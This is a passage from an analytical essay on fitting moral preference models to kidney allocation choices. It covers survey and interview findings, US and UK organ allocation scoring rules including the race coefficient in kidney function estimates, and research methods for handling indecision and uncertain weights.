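Interviewees who wanted past drinking or smoking to count had two reasons. Some treated the habit as evidence about whether the patient would take care of a new kidney, and one wanted to know that such problems were "under some level of control". Others held patients responsible for what they had done. For one of them, the habit mattered if the patient had known that it could lead to their illness.

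Answers about the number of drinks a day, like those in the survey by Freedman and colleagues, don't reveal which reason a respondent has. The two reasons can lead to different answers once respondents know more about the patient. If a heavy drinker ignored a doctor's warning but has since been sober for ten years, the backward-looking reason still applies but the forward-looking one largely doesn't. For a patient whom nobody warned and who is likely to relapse, it is mainly the forward-looking reason that applies.

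A single weight on drinking penalises these two patients equally. Averaging the two groups' responses doesn't help, because the average also penalises a patient who was never warned and has long been sober, which neither group would do. To capture both reasons, a researcher would need separate attributes for risk of relapse and responsibility, each with its own weight. Responsibility is much harder to record. Some interviewees didn't want to judge patients on past choices at all, and others first wanted to know whether the patients had been treated for addiction.

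Waiting time likewise combines several reasons for giving a patient priority. Some interviewees took a long wait as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others as a claim to be next in a fair queue. A patient who has waited eight years but is doing well on dialysis has a strong claim based on place in the queue but a weaker one based on urgency.

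### Facts that people supply for themselves

Six of the 20 interviewees expressed uncertainty about their decisions. Some wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may be inconsistent because they make different assumptions about missing facts at different times.

One interviewee had to choose between patient *A*, who had a dependent and would gain ten years of life, and patient *B*, who had none and would gain 20. The interviewee chose *A*, imagining that the dependent was a child who would be a young adult by the time the patient died. The interview materials gave only the number of dependents, but in the repeated survey from which the pair came, the dependents were elderly. If the interviewee had imagined an elderly parent on Monday and a small child on Thursday, their answer could have changed without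 any change in their values. Adding more sessions would show that the person wavers but not why, whereas stating the dependent's age might stop the wavering.

### Transforming attributes before comparing them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build the interviewees' shortcuts into a model. It works in two stages. First it transforms each attribute by a rule learned from the person's choices, such as a threshold or a curve that flattens out. Then it adds up the transformed values and compares the patients:

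$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\left(\sum_i h_i(x_i) - \sum_i h_i(y_i)\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the learned rule for attribute *i* and σ is the logistic curve. If every $h_i$ is a straight line, this is the usual linear model. In the version for real respondents, the rules can also depend on one other attribute, so that years of life gained, say, may count only for patients without dependents.

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on data from the first repeated survey, fitting it separately to each of 15 people from one study and 40 from the other. They also simulated five decision-makers with rules based on the interviews. One gave a point each for having any dependents, for the greater gain in years of life and for waiting more than six years, then added random noise.

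| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic) model | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicts real people's choices almost exactly as well as the linear one, but thresholds may still matter. The simulated people in the last column followed rules that a linear model can't express, and the linear model still predicted 85% of their choices. Most random pairs of patients differ enough for a rough approximation to predict the choice correctly, so accuracy on such pairs is a weak test of whether a model matches how somebody reasons.

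The two-stage model is easier to interpret than the neural network and gives more detail than the linear model. For one real participant, the rules it learned gave far more weight to a first dependent than to a second, and counted years of life gained only for patients without dependents. The model's accuracy for this person was 78%, compared with 76% for the linear model. But nobody asked the participant whether the rules were right, and Cousins and colleagues say that the approach still needs studies with users.

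The word "faithful" is also a little too strong. The model gives every patient a single score, so it can't reproduce the circular choices of someone who ignores small differences, which was one of the more common shortcuts in the interviews. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal decision process that people sometimes depart from. A hospital may want a model of that ideal process, but such a model corrects people's choices as well as describing them.

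### When a model may smooth out the noise

A defender of fitted utility functions can argue that nobody wants a machine to reproduce every inconsistency in people's answers. Keswani and colleagues agree that a good model should filter out noise in how people apply rules they have thought through. If a respondent picks the patient she really favours 86% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of her answers on five different days will match her real preference about 98% of the time. A model that pools many answers reduces error in a similar way, and may represent her view better than her answer on any one day.

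Pooling answers across people can also help. Boerstler and colleagues worry about a pair on which patient *A* won 52.9% of all answers, because average instability on that pair was about 14%. But if supporters of both patients choose against their usual preference equally often, this moves the result towards 50% without reversing it, and about 54% of people would usually favour *A*. The more serious doubt is whether other people would have split the same way, since the sample had only 52 people.

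The defence is weaker where precise weights matter most. People's answers to easy pairs are almost perfectly stable but reveal little about how much one attribute is worth in terms of another. Hard pairs reveal more, but people answer them less consistently. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating hard questions before basing an important policy on the answers, though they accept that a single survey may be enough when preferences are clear or when 80–90% stability will do.

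Smoothing also assumes that the inconsistency is error. If a respondent has learned something, an average mixes a view she has abandoned with the one she now holds. She may instead have filled in a missing fact differently each time, assuming once that the patient looks after a small child and once an elderly parent. The average then fits neither patient, and it doesn't help a hospital that knows the real circumstances. The respondents in all this work were members of the public judging imaginary patients. Doctors or people waiting for a kidney might waver less, or over different things.

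To separate these explanations better, researchers could show respondents a hard pair several times, add the facts that interviewees asked for, such as the age of a dependent, and then show it several more times. If the answers become consistent after that, the missing facts probably caused the earlier variation. A lasting shift in one direction before the new facts appear would suggest learning, especially if respondents can explain it and stand by their later answers. Answers that still go back and forth after the facts are added would be the best candidates for smoothing, although some may come from people who think neither patient has the better claim.

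## Organ allocation systems in use and the variables they score

Transplant programmes have to rank patients whether or not anyone's preferences are stable. Committees made up largely of transplant professionals specify which attributes count and how much, so their rules are a practical example of a moral utility function. Kidney exchanges have separate rules from the waiting lists for deceased-donor organs.

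### Points in the US exchange

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for the national waiting list, supervised by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). It also runs one of the country's several exchange programmes. Every possible match starts with 100 points and can earn more, and software picks the set of exchanges with the highest total. The table gives the main points from OPTN (2024). Patients earn 0.07 points a day, or about 25.6 a year, so each entry can also be expressed as waiting time.

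| Feature of the match | Points | Equivalent wait |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch on the main tissue types | 10 | 5 months |
| Patient and new donor registered at the same hospital | 75 | 2.9 years |
| Patient under 18 when registered | 100 | 3.9 years |
| Patient once donated an organ | 150 | 5.9 years |
| Patient's blood type (AB, A, B, O) | 0, 25, 50, 100 | up to 3.9 years |
| Own donor's blood type (O, B, A, AB) | 0, 100, 250, 500 | up to 20 years |
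| Sensitisation of 80–84%, 98%, 100% | 125, 1,250, 2,000 | up to 78 years |
| Own donor has given a kidney but patient got none | 1,000,000 | 39,000 years |

Sensitisation is the estimated share of donors whose kidneys a patient's antibodies would attack. These antibodies often result from a pregnancy, a transfusion or an earlier transplant.

These points stand for different things. Those for a past donation repay a debt, those for a shared hospital reflect convenience, and the 500 points for a type AB donor reflect how hard such pairs are to match, not the patient's merits. *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* gives two reasons for the points on blood type and sensitisation, which are meant to give hard-to-match patients fairer access and to stop hard-to-match pairs from accumulating in the pool. The first reason is moral, but the second depends on a forecast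 of who will join the pool, so the right number of points could change even if nobody's values did.

The program may also arrange fewer transplants to help a sensitised patient. Suppose a type O patient with 100% sensitisation has a type A donor, and a type A patient with 50% sensitisation has a type O donor. These two pairs can swap. But the second pair could instead join a three-way exchange with two unsensitised pairs, a type O patient with a type B donor and a type B patient with a type A donor. If nothing else earns points, the swap scores 2,450 + 145 = 2,595 and the three-way exchange scores 145 + 300 + 400 = 845. The program therefore selects two transplants over three, which Freedman and colleagues ruled out in their experiment. This is defensible, since the sensitised patient may never get another chance, but the program's choice depends on the size of the sensitisation bonus.

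The million points go to patients whom the OPTN calls orphans. Excluding points for waiting time, no other match can earn more than 3,110 points, so it would take more than 300 of the best ordinary matches to outweigh one orphan. In practice, orphans therefore have absolute priority, even though the weight is finite.

The OPTN's kidney committee proposed most of these values, the public commented on them in August 2015, and the Board approved them that December. They took effect in October 2019, according to the OPTN's *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). Under the old rules, as described in the OPTN's proposal, a perfect tissue match earned 200 points and sensitisation of 80% or more earned 125. The reform cut the points for a perfect match to 10 and raised those for sensitisation to as much as 2,000. In 2019 the OPTN also clarified that a patient with several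 willing donors gets points only for the donor whose blood type earns the fewest, because having more donors makes a patient easier to match.

### The British order of priorities

The UK scheme has no single total. The Kidney Advisory Group drew up its policy for NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, and a separate governance group approved the current version in March 2026. Four times a year, software looks for the best set of exchanges by applying five criteria in strict order, as NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) sets out:

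1. As many two-way exchanges as possible, counting three-way exchanges that contain one.
2. As many transplants as possible.
3. As few three-way exchanges as possible.
4. As many two-way exchanges as possible inside the three-way ones.
5. The highest total match score.

A three-way exchange contains a two-way one if two of its pairs could also swap directly. If the third pair drops out, those two can still go ahead. This is probably why the first criterion comes before the number of transplants. Because of this order, the UK program, too, will sometimes choose two transplants over three, when the alternative is a three-way exchange that could not go ahead at all if one pair withdrew.

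The match score breaks any remaining ties. A patient gets 50 points for each earlier matching run they took part in, up to 50 points for sensitisation, and up to 15 points for a good tissue match. A match gets 3 more points if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart, presumably so that neither patient gets a much older kidney than their own donor gives. The score gives no points for being a child or for having donated in the past.

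In the US exchange, complete sensitisation counts as much as 78 years of waiting. In the UK score, it counts as much as one matching run, or three months. But the UK's points for waiting also partly account for sensitisation, because sensitised patients stay in the pool longer and collect 50 points every quarter. The difference in weights therefore doesn't show that the British care about 300 times less about sensitised patients. Interpreting the weight on one attribute requires knowing what the other attributes already cover.

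### Scoring patients and kidneys on the US waiting list

For kidneys from deceased donors, the OPTN also uses predictions of how long patients will live and organs will work. Estimated post-transplant survival (EPTS) depends on a patient's age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous organ transplant. The formula contains interaction terms because diabetes changes how much the other three count. The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) grades the organ using the donor's age, height, weight, high blood pressure, diabetes, cause of death and kidney function, and whether the donor died because the heart stopped. OPTN (2013) announced rules that give the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival priority for the best 20% of kidneys.

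Neither the donor index nor the survival score is very accurate. Statisticians often measure the accuracy of such scores by how often they correctly identify which of two random cases will last longer, where guessing would give 50%. Published estimates are about 60% for the donor index and just under 70% for the survival score.

EPTS also predicts only part of what most people would care about. It ignores quality of life, and it estimates survival with a transplant without subtracting survival on dialysis. Suppose one patient would live 20 years with a transplant and 12 without it, and another would live 15 years with it and 5 without. The second would gain more, 10 years against 8, but the first gets the better score. In the 2000s the OPTN considered but didn't adopt a measure called life years from transplant, which estimated the gain and counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with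 a working kidney.

The OPTN has limited the influence of both scores. According to OPTN (2025), its kidney committee discussed matching patients to kidneys across the whole range of expected survival but decided to keep the rule for the top 20%. Members doubted that the scores were good enough across that range and worried about access for patients in the middle. A drawback of the rule is that a patient who just misses the top 20% gets none of the advantage, though the prediction can hardly distinguish her from one who just makes it.

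The donor index also included the donor's race until the OPTN recently removed it. Race had probably served partly as a proxy for variants of the APOL1 gene, which are most common in people with recent African ancestry and can make a transplanted kidney fail sooner. Testing donors would identify the variants directly, but a member told the committee in November 2025 that only a research study was doing so (OPTN, 2025).

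Another proposal before the committee, "waiting time inversion", would give hard-to-place kidneys first to people who have waited less. Patients who have waited longest have high priority for many organs and may therefore turn down a poor one, and long dialysis can make them less suited to it. A score could represent this policy only by including an interaction between waiting time and kidney quality.

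### Replacing the categories with one score

Under the current rules, the computer first sorts patients into ranked categories and then uses points to order the patients within each category. A patient in a lower category can't overtake one in a higher category, however many points she has. The OPTN planned to replace this system with "continuous distribution", in which every patient gets a composite score,

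$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x_k)$$

where $r_k$ is a rating scale that converts attribute *k* into a number from 0 to 1 and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight. This is an additive utility function of the kind that researchers fit to surveys.

Lung allocation already uses a weighted score. When the score began in 2023, medical urgency and expected survival could each earn 25 of the 100 points, being under 18 earned 20, and a past organ donation earned 5. Short patients got up to 5 points because few lungs fit them. Those points depend on the share of donors who would be the wrong size, which for many diagnoses OPTN puts at about 52% for a patient 145 cm tall and 99% for one 120 cm tall. The score therefore uses height only to estimate how hard it is to find lungs that fit. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that transplant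 rates rose in early studies of the new system. This is encouraging, but other weights might have done as well or better.

The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process to help choose weights for kidney allocation. It asked professionals and the public to compare attributes two at a time and say which matters more and by how much. If somebody thinks that urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as waiting time, then urgency should matter six times as much as waiting time. The weights for urgency, survival and waiting time are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the answers are inconsistent, software calculates compromise weights.

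These questions ask about attributes directly, whereas respondents in the kidney experiments chose between patients. Asking about attributes is easier, because a few comparisons cover every possible patient, but the answers are harder to interpret. "Is waiting time more important than survival?" has no clear meaning until someone says how much of each. Suppose waiting time has a weight of 20 points and its rating rises steadily from 0 at no wait to 1 at ten years. A patient who has waited eight years then leads one who has waited four by 8 points. If the committee stretches the scale to 20 years, the lead falls to 4. If the second patient is 6 points ahead on survival, the first gets the kidney on the ten-year scale and the second gets it on the 20-year scale, though the weights are the same. A participant who didn't know the scale could hardly have meant to endorse either result.

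According to NHSBT's *Kidney Offering Scheme*, the designers of the UK's waiting-list scheme simulated several possible schemes and compared the results, looking for the best compromise between objectives such as equal access across regions and better matching of kidneys to patients. This is close to what Zilberstein and colleagues recommend, except that the objectives came from the designers and their working groups rather than from the public.

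The American kidney score never took effect. In October 2023 the committee was still reviewing its rating scales and weights (OPTN, 2023). HRSA then ordered a pause in all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025, until the OPTN had dealt with allocation out of sequence, in which the organisations that recover organs skip patients on the list. One committee member objected that both efforts could continue together and that the new score would relieve many of the problems. The project was still on hold in November 2025, and in April 2026 some of the contractors who were to support the OPTN's committees had not started work (OPTN, 2026). The ranked categories therefore probably still govern kidney allocation in late 2026.

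### The race coefficient

The best-documented measurement error in these systems affected waiting time, the least disputed attribute. A US patient's waiting time begins when they start dialysis or, if they are already on the list, when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres per minute or less. Laboratories use formulas to estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Studies from the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black participants, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The formulas therefore raised the estimate for every Black patient by 16–18%, according to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*.

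The formula delayed Black patients by multiplying their estimated kidney function by 1.16. Suppose two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine, but only one is Black. When the other patient's estimate falls to 20 and they qualify, the Black patient's estimate is 23.2, which is too high. The Black patient's estimate doesn't reach 20 until the other's is 20/1.16, or about 17.2. If both lose 3 units of function a year, that takes another 11 months. In a queue ordered largely by waiting time, the Black patient stays 11 months behind unless their waiting time begins sooner because they start dialysis.

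In July 2022 the OPTN required hospitals to estimate kidney function without using race. On 5 December its Board voted unanimously to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost under the earlier estimates (OPTN, 2022), and the change took effect on 5 January 2023 (OPTN, *Policies*, 2024). Hospitals had to search their records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier and apply for corrections. By March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit for an average of about two years of waiting, the Associated Press reported.

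A 2026 study by Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues, reported by HCPLive, found that the policy led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The rate has since levelled off. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, says this is because the policy was correcting a past disadvantage and that correction is now complete. He adds that other groups did not get fewer transplants. This is a little surprising, since moving some people up a queue moves others down, but the loss may have been spread too thinly to notice or offset by a growing supply of kidneys. The policy couldn't help people whose doctors never referred them for a transplant because their kidney function had been overestimated.

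The error was in the number of years patients were recorded as having waited, so a survey of moral preferences would not have revealed it. Respondents told that one patient had waited three years and another two would reasonably have favoured the first, and the fitted weight on waiting could have been correct. Hospitals could repair the error because they had kept old laboratory results. Such a repair is rarely possible for something that nobody recorded, such as whether a patient had small children at the time.

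The formula without race is also inexact. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2021 that it underestimates Black participants' kidney function by a median of 3.6 units, whereas the old formula overestimated it by 3.7. An underestimate means earlier access for a patient waiting for a kidney, but it could harm someone who needs a drug that doctors withhold when kidney function is low. Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

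Another option is to stop counting time before dialysis as waiting time, as the US National Academies recommended to the OPTN in 2022. This would have made the estimate irrelevant to a patient's place in the queue. Critics replied that patients do better if they get a kidney before they need dialysis, and that there are other ways to reduce the disparities.

### What the rules reveal about values

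The points in an official system are good evidence of which considerations an institution will defend in public. The US exchange gives points to children and past donors but does not score drinking, criminal records or dependents, although many respondents in the kidney surveys wanted drinking to count. The race case shows that a wrong measurement can set patients back years even if everyone agrees on the weights.

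An institution's use of certain weights is weak evidence that they are right. The OPTN cut the points for a perfect tissue match by 95% in a single reform, so either the old number or the new one must have been badly wrong, unless the medical facts had changed as much. A committee's weights may also reflect what its members could agree on, or what the software already handled.

The rules do not fully determine who gets a kidney, because organisations skip patients on the list and surgeons decline offers. One member of the kidney committee described a surgeon who turned down every lower-quality kidney, even for much older patients. Weights inferred from actual transplants would therefore reflect the combined effect of the rules, decisions to bypass them and each hospital's tolerance for risk.

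A hospital has to put a patient on the waiting list before the patient can be scored. It may consider insurance, family support and whether the patient is likely to take medication reliably, so factors that earn no points can still determine who is scored. AST (2026), a briefing from the American Society of Transplantation, reports on a bill in Congress that would ban discrimination against disabled people in access to transplants. One version has passed the House, and another has cleared a Senate committee.

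### Whether to leave out social worth

In the early 1960s a Seattle hospital had far more patients than dialysis machines and asked a committee of local citizens to choose whom to treat. To judge social worth, the committee considered income, education, occupation, church attendance and number of dependents. Critics found that the members had favoured people much like themselves. In 1969 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher still argued that a patient's past services and likely contribution to society should count. James Childress replied the next year that, once doctors have decided who could benefit medically, choosing patients by chance or by queue respects their equal dignity better than ranking them by social worth.

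The case for excluding social contribution from organ allocation holds even if people contribute unequally, because nobody has a reliable measure of contribution and the people who assess it bring their own prejudices. Organ donation also depends on the trust of families from every part of society, who might stop donating if they thought the organs went to the successful. Survey respondents who would give a kidney to a nurse over a burglar can, without contradiction, object to hospitals investigating patients' lives, because the survey question covers only the choice between two patients and not whether an institution should collect such information.

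Supporters of a broader score reply that leaving a variable out is also a weighting, because it sets the weight to zero. If two patients are medically alike and one is raising three children alone, a rule that ignores dependents treats the children's loss as irrelevant, which is a moral claim that needs a defence. Social position also still affects the result when the score leaves out social variables. Poorer patients are more likely to have diabetes and to start dialysis without having seen a specialist, and both diabetes and time on dialysis lower the survival score.

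The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but a weight of zero differs in practice from even a tiny positive one. Any positive weight on social contribution would require the hospital to look into every patient's past, and the intrusion, the errors and the loss of trust would be almost as great with a tiny weight as with a large one. A designer can therefore have good reason to choose exactly zero even if contribution matters somewhat. Because the committee chose to omit the variable rather than overlooking it, it can check how the omission affects different groups.

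The argument also doesn't apply equally to everything people call social worth. Priority for past donors already rewards one kind of contribution, which is easy to verify, was made to the transplant system itself, and can be rewarded without judging a person's whole life. Dependents are an intermediate case. A committee that counted them would be considering harm to third parties without rating the patient's character, and a hospital could fairly easily verify that a patient has small children. But counting dependents would systematically disadvantage people who couldn't have children or chose not to, and the committee would have to justify that to them.

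## Tests of methods that allow for missing or conflicting considerations

An allocation committee has to put a number on every attribute, even if the number is zero. Researchers have tried to avoid this with methods such as letting people decline to choose, asking what they want from a rule as a whole, or making decisions that remain sound under a range of weights. These methods work much better for a variable whose weight is unknown than for one that nobody recorded.

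### Letting people decline to choose

The simplest change to a survey is to add a third answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) showed people pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a 15-question pilot, 60 people had to choose a patient, while another 62 could flip a coin instead.

| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
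|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

Dropping the coin flips gives the more popular patients 88.7% of the remaining votes, while splitting each flip equally gives them 77.3%. People who had to choose gave them 83.4%, and McElfresh and colleagues statistically reject both ways of treating the flips. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient if people had been required to choose. So people often seem to flip a coin even though they lean towards one of the patients.

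The option to flip a coin matters most when the difference between patients is trivial. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to a patient who had three drinks a week over an otherwise identical patient who had four. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced choices would give that one-drink difference a large weight.

McElfresh and colleagues formalise five explanations for a coin flip. In each, a person gives a score to all three possible answers, adds random noise, and picks the answer with the highest total. With $S_1$ and $S_2$ as the scores for choosing patients *i* and *j*, and $S_0$ as the score for flipping a coin,

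$$P(\text{flip}) = \frac{e^{S_0}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

The explanations differ in the scores. A threshold λ sets how readily the person flips, and $S_2$ is $S_1$ with the patients swapped.

| A person flips when | $S_1$ | $S_0$ | People it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are nearly equal | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $\lambda$ | 29 |
| The patients are far apart | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i)-u(j)\rvert-\lambda$ | 11 |
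| Neither has a strong claim | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ | 8 |
| Both have a strong claim | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i),u(j)\}-\lambda$ | 22 |
| Neither is better on every attribute | *i*'s smallest advantage on any attribute | $\lambda$ | 0 |

The last column comes from a larger study, in which 132 people each judged 40 random pairs. The researchers left out 26 people who never flipped a coin. For each of the remaining 106, they fitted every model to half of the person's answers and tested it on the other half. A neural network did best for 30 people, and a standard logistic model or random guessing did best for six.

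No single explanation fits everyone, and the differences between them are small. For a typical person, the "both have a strong claim" model gave the actual answers a probability of about 44%, compared with 41% for the standard model and 33% for guessing. The formula in the last row is a crude version of conflict, since it uses only one attribute and ignores how strong the considerations on each side are. Its poor result is therefore limited evidence against the idea that people flip a coin because considerations conflict.

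Another 132 people judged the same pairs without the option to flip a coin. The two models based on the difference between patients predicted their answers better than the standard model did. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that indecision shapes forced answers too, but it may instead result from their limiting every weight to between −1 and 1. The two difference models score the patients at $u(i)-u(j)$ and $u(j)-u(i)$, so the gap between the scores is twice $u(i)-u(j)$, and the models can describe people who answer more consistently within the same limits. This would also explain why the two models fit equally well despite their opposite accounts of indecision.

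All five explanations use only the recorded attributes. If someone flips a coin because the description leaves out something important, the analysis will attribute the flip to one of those five.

### Conflict, indifference and the number of questions

Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference by how much is at stake. Let $\omega_j$ be a person's weight on attribute *j*, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let $\Delta_j$ be the first option's advantage on that attribute. Then

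$$r = \sum_j \omega_j\lvert\Delta_j\rvert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = \sum_j \omega_j\Delta_j$$

Here *r* is the total strength of the considerations on both sides, and κ is what remains after they cancel. A person is indifferent if *r* is below a threshold, and conflicted if *r* is above that threshold but the size of κ is less than a set fraction of *r*.

Suppose two attributes have equal weight and both the threshold and the fraction are 0.25. Advantages of 0.8 and −0.7 give $r = 0.75$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, which is a conflict, while advantages of 0.1 and 0 give $r = 0.05$ and the same $\kappa$, which is indifference. A Bradley–Terry model uses only $\kappa$, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

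People seem to experience this difficulty. Flanigan and Si searched the 20 kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues for hedging, self-correction and similar signs of indecision. They found such signs in 18 interviews, and eight people showed them on at least two of their three pairs of patients.

Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 people who each cared about five attributes. A program selected the questions and estimated each person's weights for the attributes, on the assumption that the answers followed a Bradley–Terry model. When a simulated person was conflicted or indifferent but had to answer, they followed one of three habits. The losses below are shares of the utility at stake, given first for random choices among five candidates and then for the worst possible choice.

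| Habit when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that settles the matter | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error, but they still pointed in roughly the right direction, which kept the average losses small. This is reassuring if a program uses the weights to make many routine decisions, but much less so if someone reads them as a measure of what people value.

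In another set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided. With thresholds of 0.4, a program that used these reports brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a possible 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for a program that learned from people who always chose exactly as a Bradley–Terry model assumes and 0.34 for one that discarded the undecided answers. The reports help because a choice shows only which side has more weight, while a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly equal. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference, so a survey may need only one extra answer option.

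These gains are probably near the upper limit. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might use the button to avoid effort, and that reports may help less when the program doesn't choose its questions. The program was also given the formula behind the reports, though it did almost as well when it had to estimate the thresholds. In the study by McElfresh and colleagues, respondents flipped coins for different reasons. A program that treated every flip as a sign of near balance would misinterpret somebody who flips whenever both patients have a strong claim. The simulated people also cared only about the five attributes the program was given, so the results don't show how well it would do with one missing.

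### Asking for priorities first

Some priorities concern a whole rule and can't be inferred from choices between single cases, however people are allowed to answer. Flanigan and Si therefore propose asking people directly how the rule should and shouldn't behave. A program turns each stated priority into a utility function over rules. As the person then compares cases, the program prompts them for reasons, adds any new priorities, and reinterprets the earlier answers. Because the implications of each priority for each question are known, every answer narrows the range of possible weights.

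Nobody has yet tried this on people, and Flanigan and Si leave the details to future empirical work. The procedure also needs questions about whole rules, because single cases can't reveal the weight on a priority such as equality. In their example, a respondent who cares about equality and about a relative considers how to allocate two goods. Giving each recipient one good scores $w + 0.5(1-w)$, where *w* is the weight on equality, and giving both to the relative scores $1-w$. If she prefers one each, *w* must be above one third, which no number of questions about one good at a time could show.

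The method's weak point is translating a sentence such as "don't let the same people always lose" into a utility function. Flanigan and Si answer that an approximate list of priorities can still be more faithful than a model that cannot represent them, and that the program can ask again when its interpretation would affect a decision. They also expect people to mention their most important priorities most readily. The kidney surveys give some reason to doubt this, since few people mentioned dependents unprompted but most considered them when a description included them.

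### Choosing under a range of weights

Even after many questions, some weights will remain uncertain. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, designed a method for officials who have to choose an allocation policy anyway, such as those who assign scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. They describe each policy *x* by measures such as its efficiency and fairness, and keep the set $\mathcal{U}$ of all weights consistent with an official's answers so far. The recommended policy solves

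$$\max_x\ \min_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\ u^{\top}x$$

which means that it has the best worst case. Their other version minimises the greatest regret, the most utility the official could lose by not having picked a different policy.

An example with two patients illustrates these rules. Suppose a year of life counts for 1 point and a dependent child for *w* points, and the answers so far show only that *w* is between 1 and 9. Patient *P* would gain 12 years and has no children. Patient *Q* would gain 8 years and has one child.

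| | *P* | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Utility if *w* = 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Utility if *w* = 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Worst case | 12 | 9 |
| Greatest regret from choosing this patient | 5 | 3 |

The worst-case rule chooses *P*, and the regret rule chooses *Q*. The worst-case rule's choice also depends on how the analyst writes the utility function. Suppose the analyst subtracts *w* points for having no child instead of adding *w* points for having one. This leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged, but *P* now scores $12-w$, which can be as low as 3, while *Q* scores 8, so the worst-case rule switches to *Q*. Regret depends only on the difference between the patients' scores, so it stays the same. This is a good reason to prefer the regret rule when the weights come from pairwise comparisons.

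The same reasoning can guide the next question. Asking whether a child outweighs five years of life would cut the interval for *w* in half, but an answer of "no" would leave the choice between *P* and *Q* open. Asking about four years would divide the interval less evenly, but either answer would settle the choice. Vayanos and colleagues apply this principle by choosing the question that most improves the final recommendation, assuming the least helpful answer. In their simulations, this beat methods that mainly try to reduce uncertainty.

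*Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on online workers, who compared pairs of policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The policies were described using British data. Each person answered one series of questions chosen by the robust method and another chosen at random, with questions in between to clear their memory. Half did the robust series first. At the end, each participant chose between the policies the program recommended after each series. Among 193 participants, the robust method outperformed random questions by 21% at recommending policies with a higher utility.

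The design is strong because participants judged the recommendations themselves and each person served as their own comparison. Random questions are also a stronger baseline than they sound, since they came second in the earlier simulations. Still, preferring one recommendation to another doesn't show that either was good.

The guarantee covers only the weights in the set. If nobody had recorded *Q*'s child, the analyst would see 12 years against 8 with no interval, and both rules would choose *P*. The method tolerates limited inconsistency in people's answers, which can allow for a missing consideration with a small influence, but a large influence may lead it to rule out the person's true weights.

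### Correcting the judgments

The methods described so far mostly take people's answers as given. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) want to estimate what people would say if they knew more and were less confused or biased. They borrow this aim from ideal observer theory, which treats the judgments of an informed, rational and impartial observer as a guide to what is right. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get a kidney. A program trained on hundreds of his own choices could estimate what he would have chosen when rested and informed. If the estimate differed from his choice, he would have reason to think again, but he would still make the final decision.

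The procedure begins with a survey of which features should and shouldn't count. Researchers tidy up the answers, add features that ethicists have proposed, and ask new participants whether to add or remove any. These steps make the procedure more likely than the other methods to find a missing feature. People then choose between patients whose features conflict, or opt for a coin flip, and the researchers use machine learning to fit a model to each person's choices.

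Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave the corrections for ignorance, confusion and bias until last. They would measure ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their judgments change. They would detect confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features and looking for weights that appear only in the longer descriptions. They would reduce bias by hiding features such as race and checking for indirect effects. They had begun collecting features and choices by 2021, but say they had not tested all of the corrections.

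A critic can object that the corrections require the moral knowledge they are supposed to provide, because researchers have to decide which facts to supply. Learning that heavy drinking runs in families may make respondents more lenient towards a drinker, while learning how often drinkers lose a transplanted kidney may make them harsher. Even if both facts are true, a researcher who supplies only one has already taken a side on whether blame or prognosis matters more.

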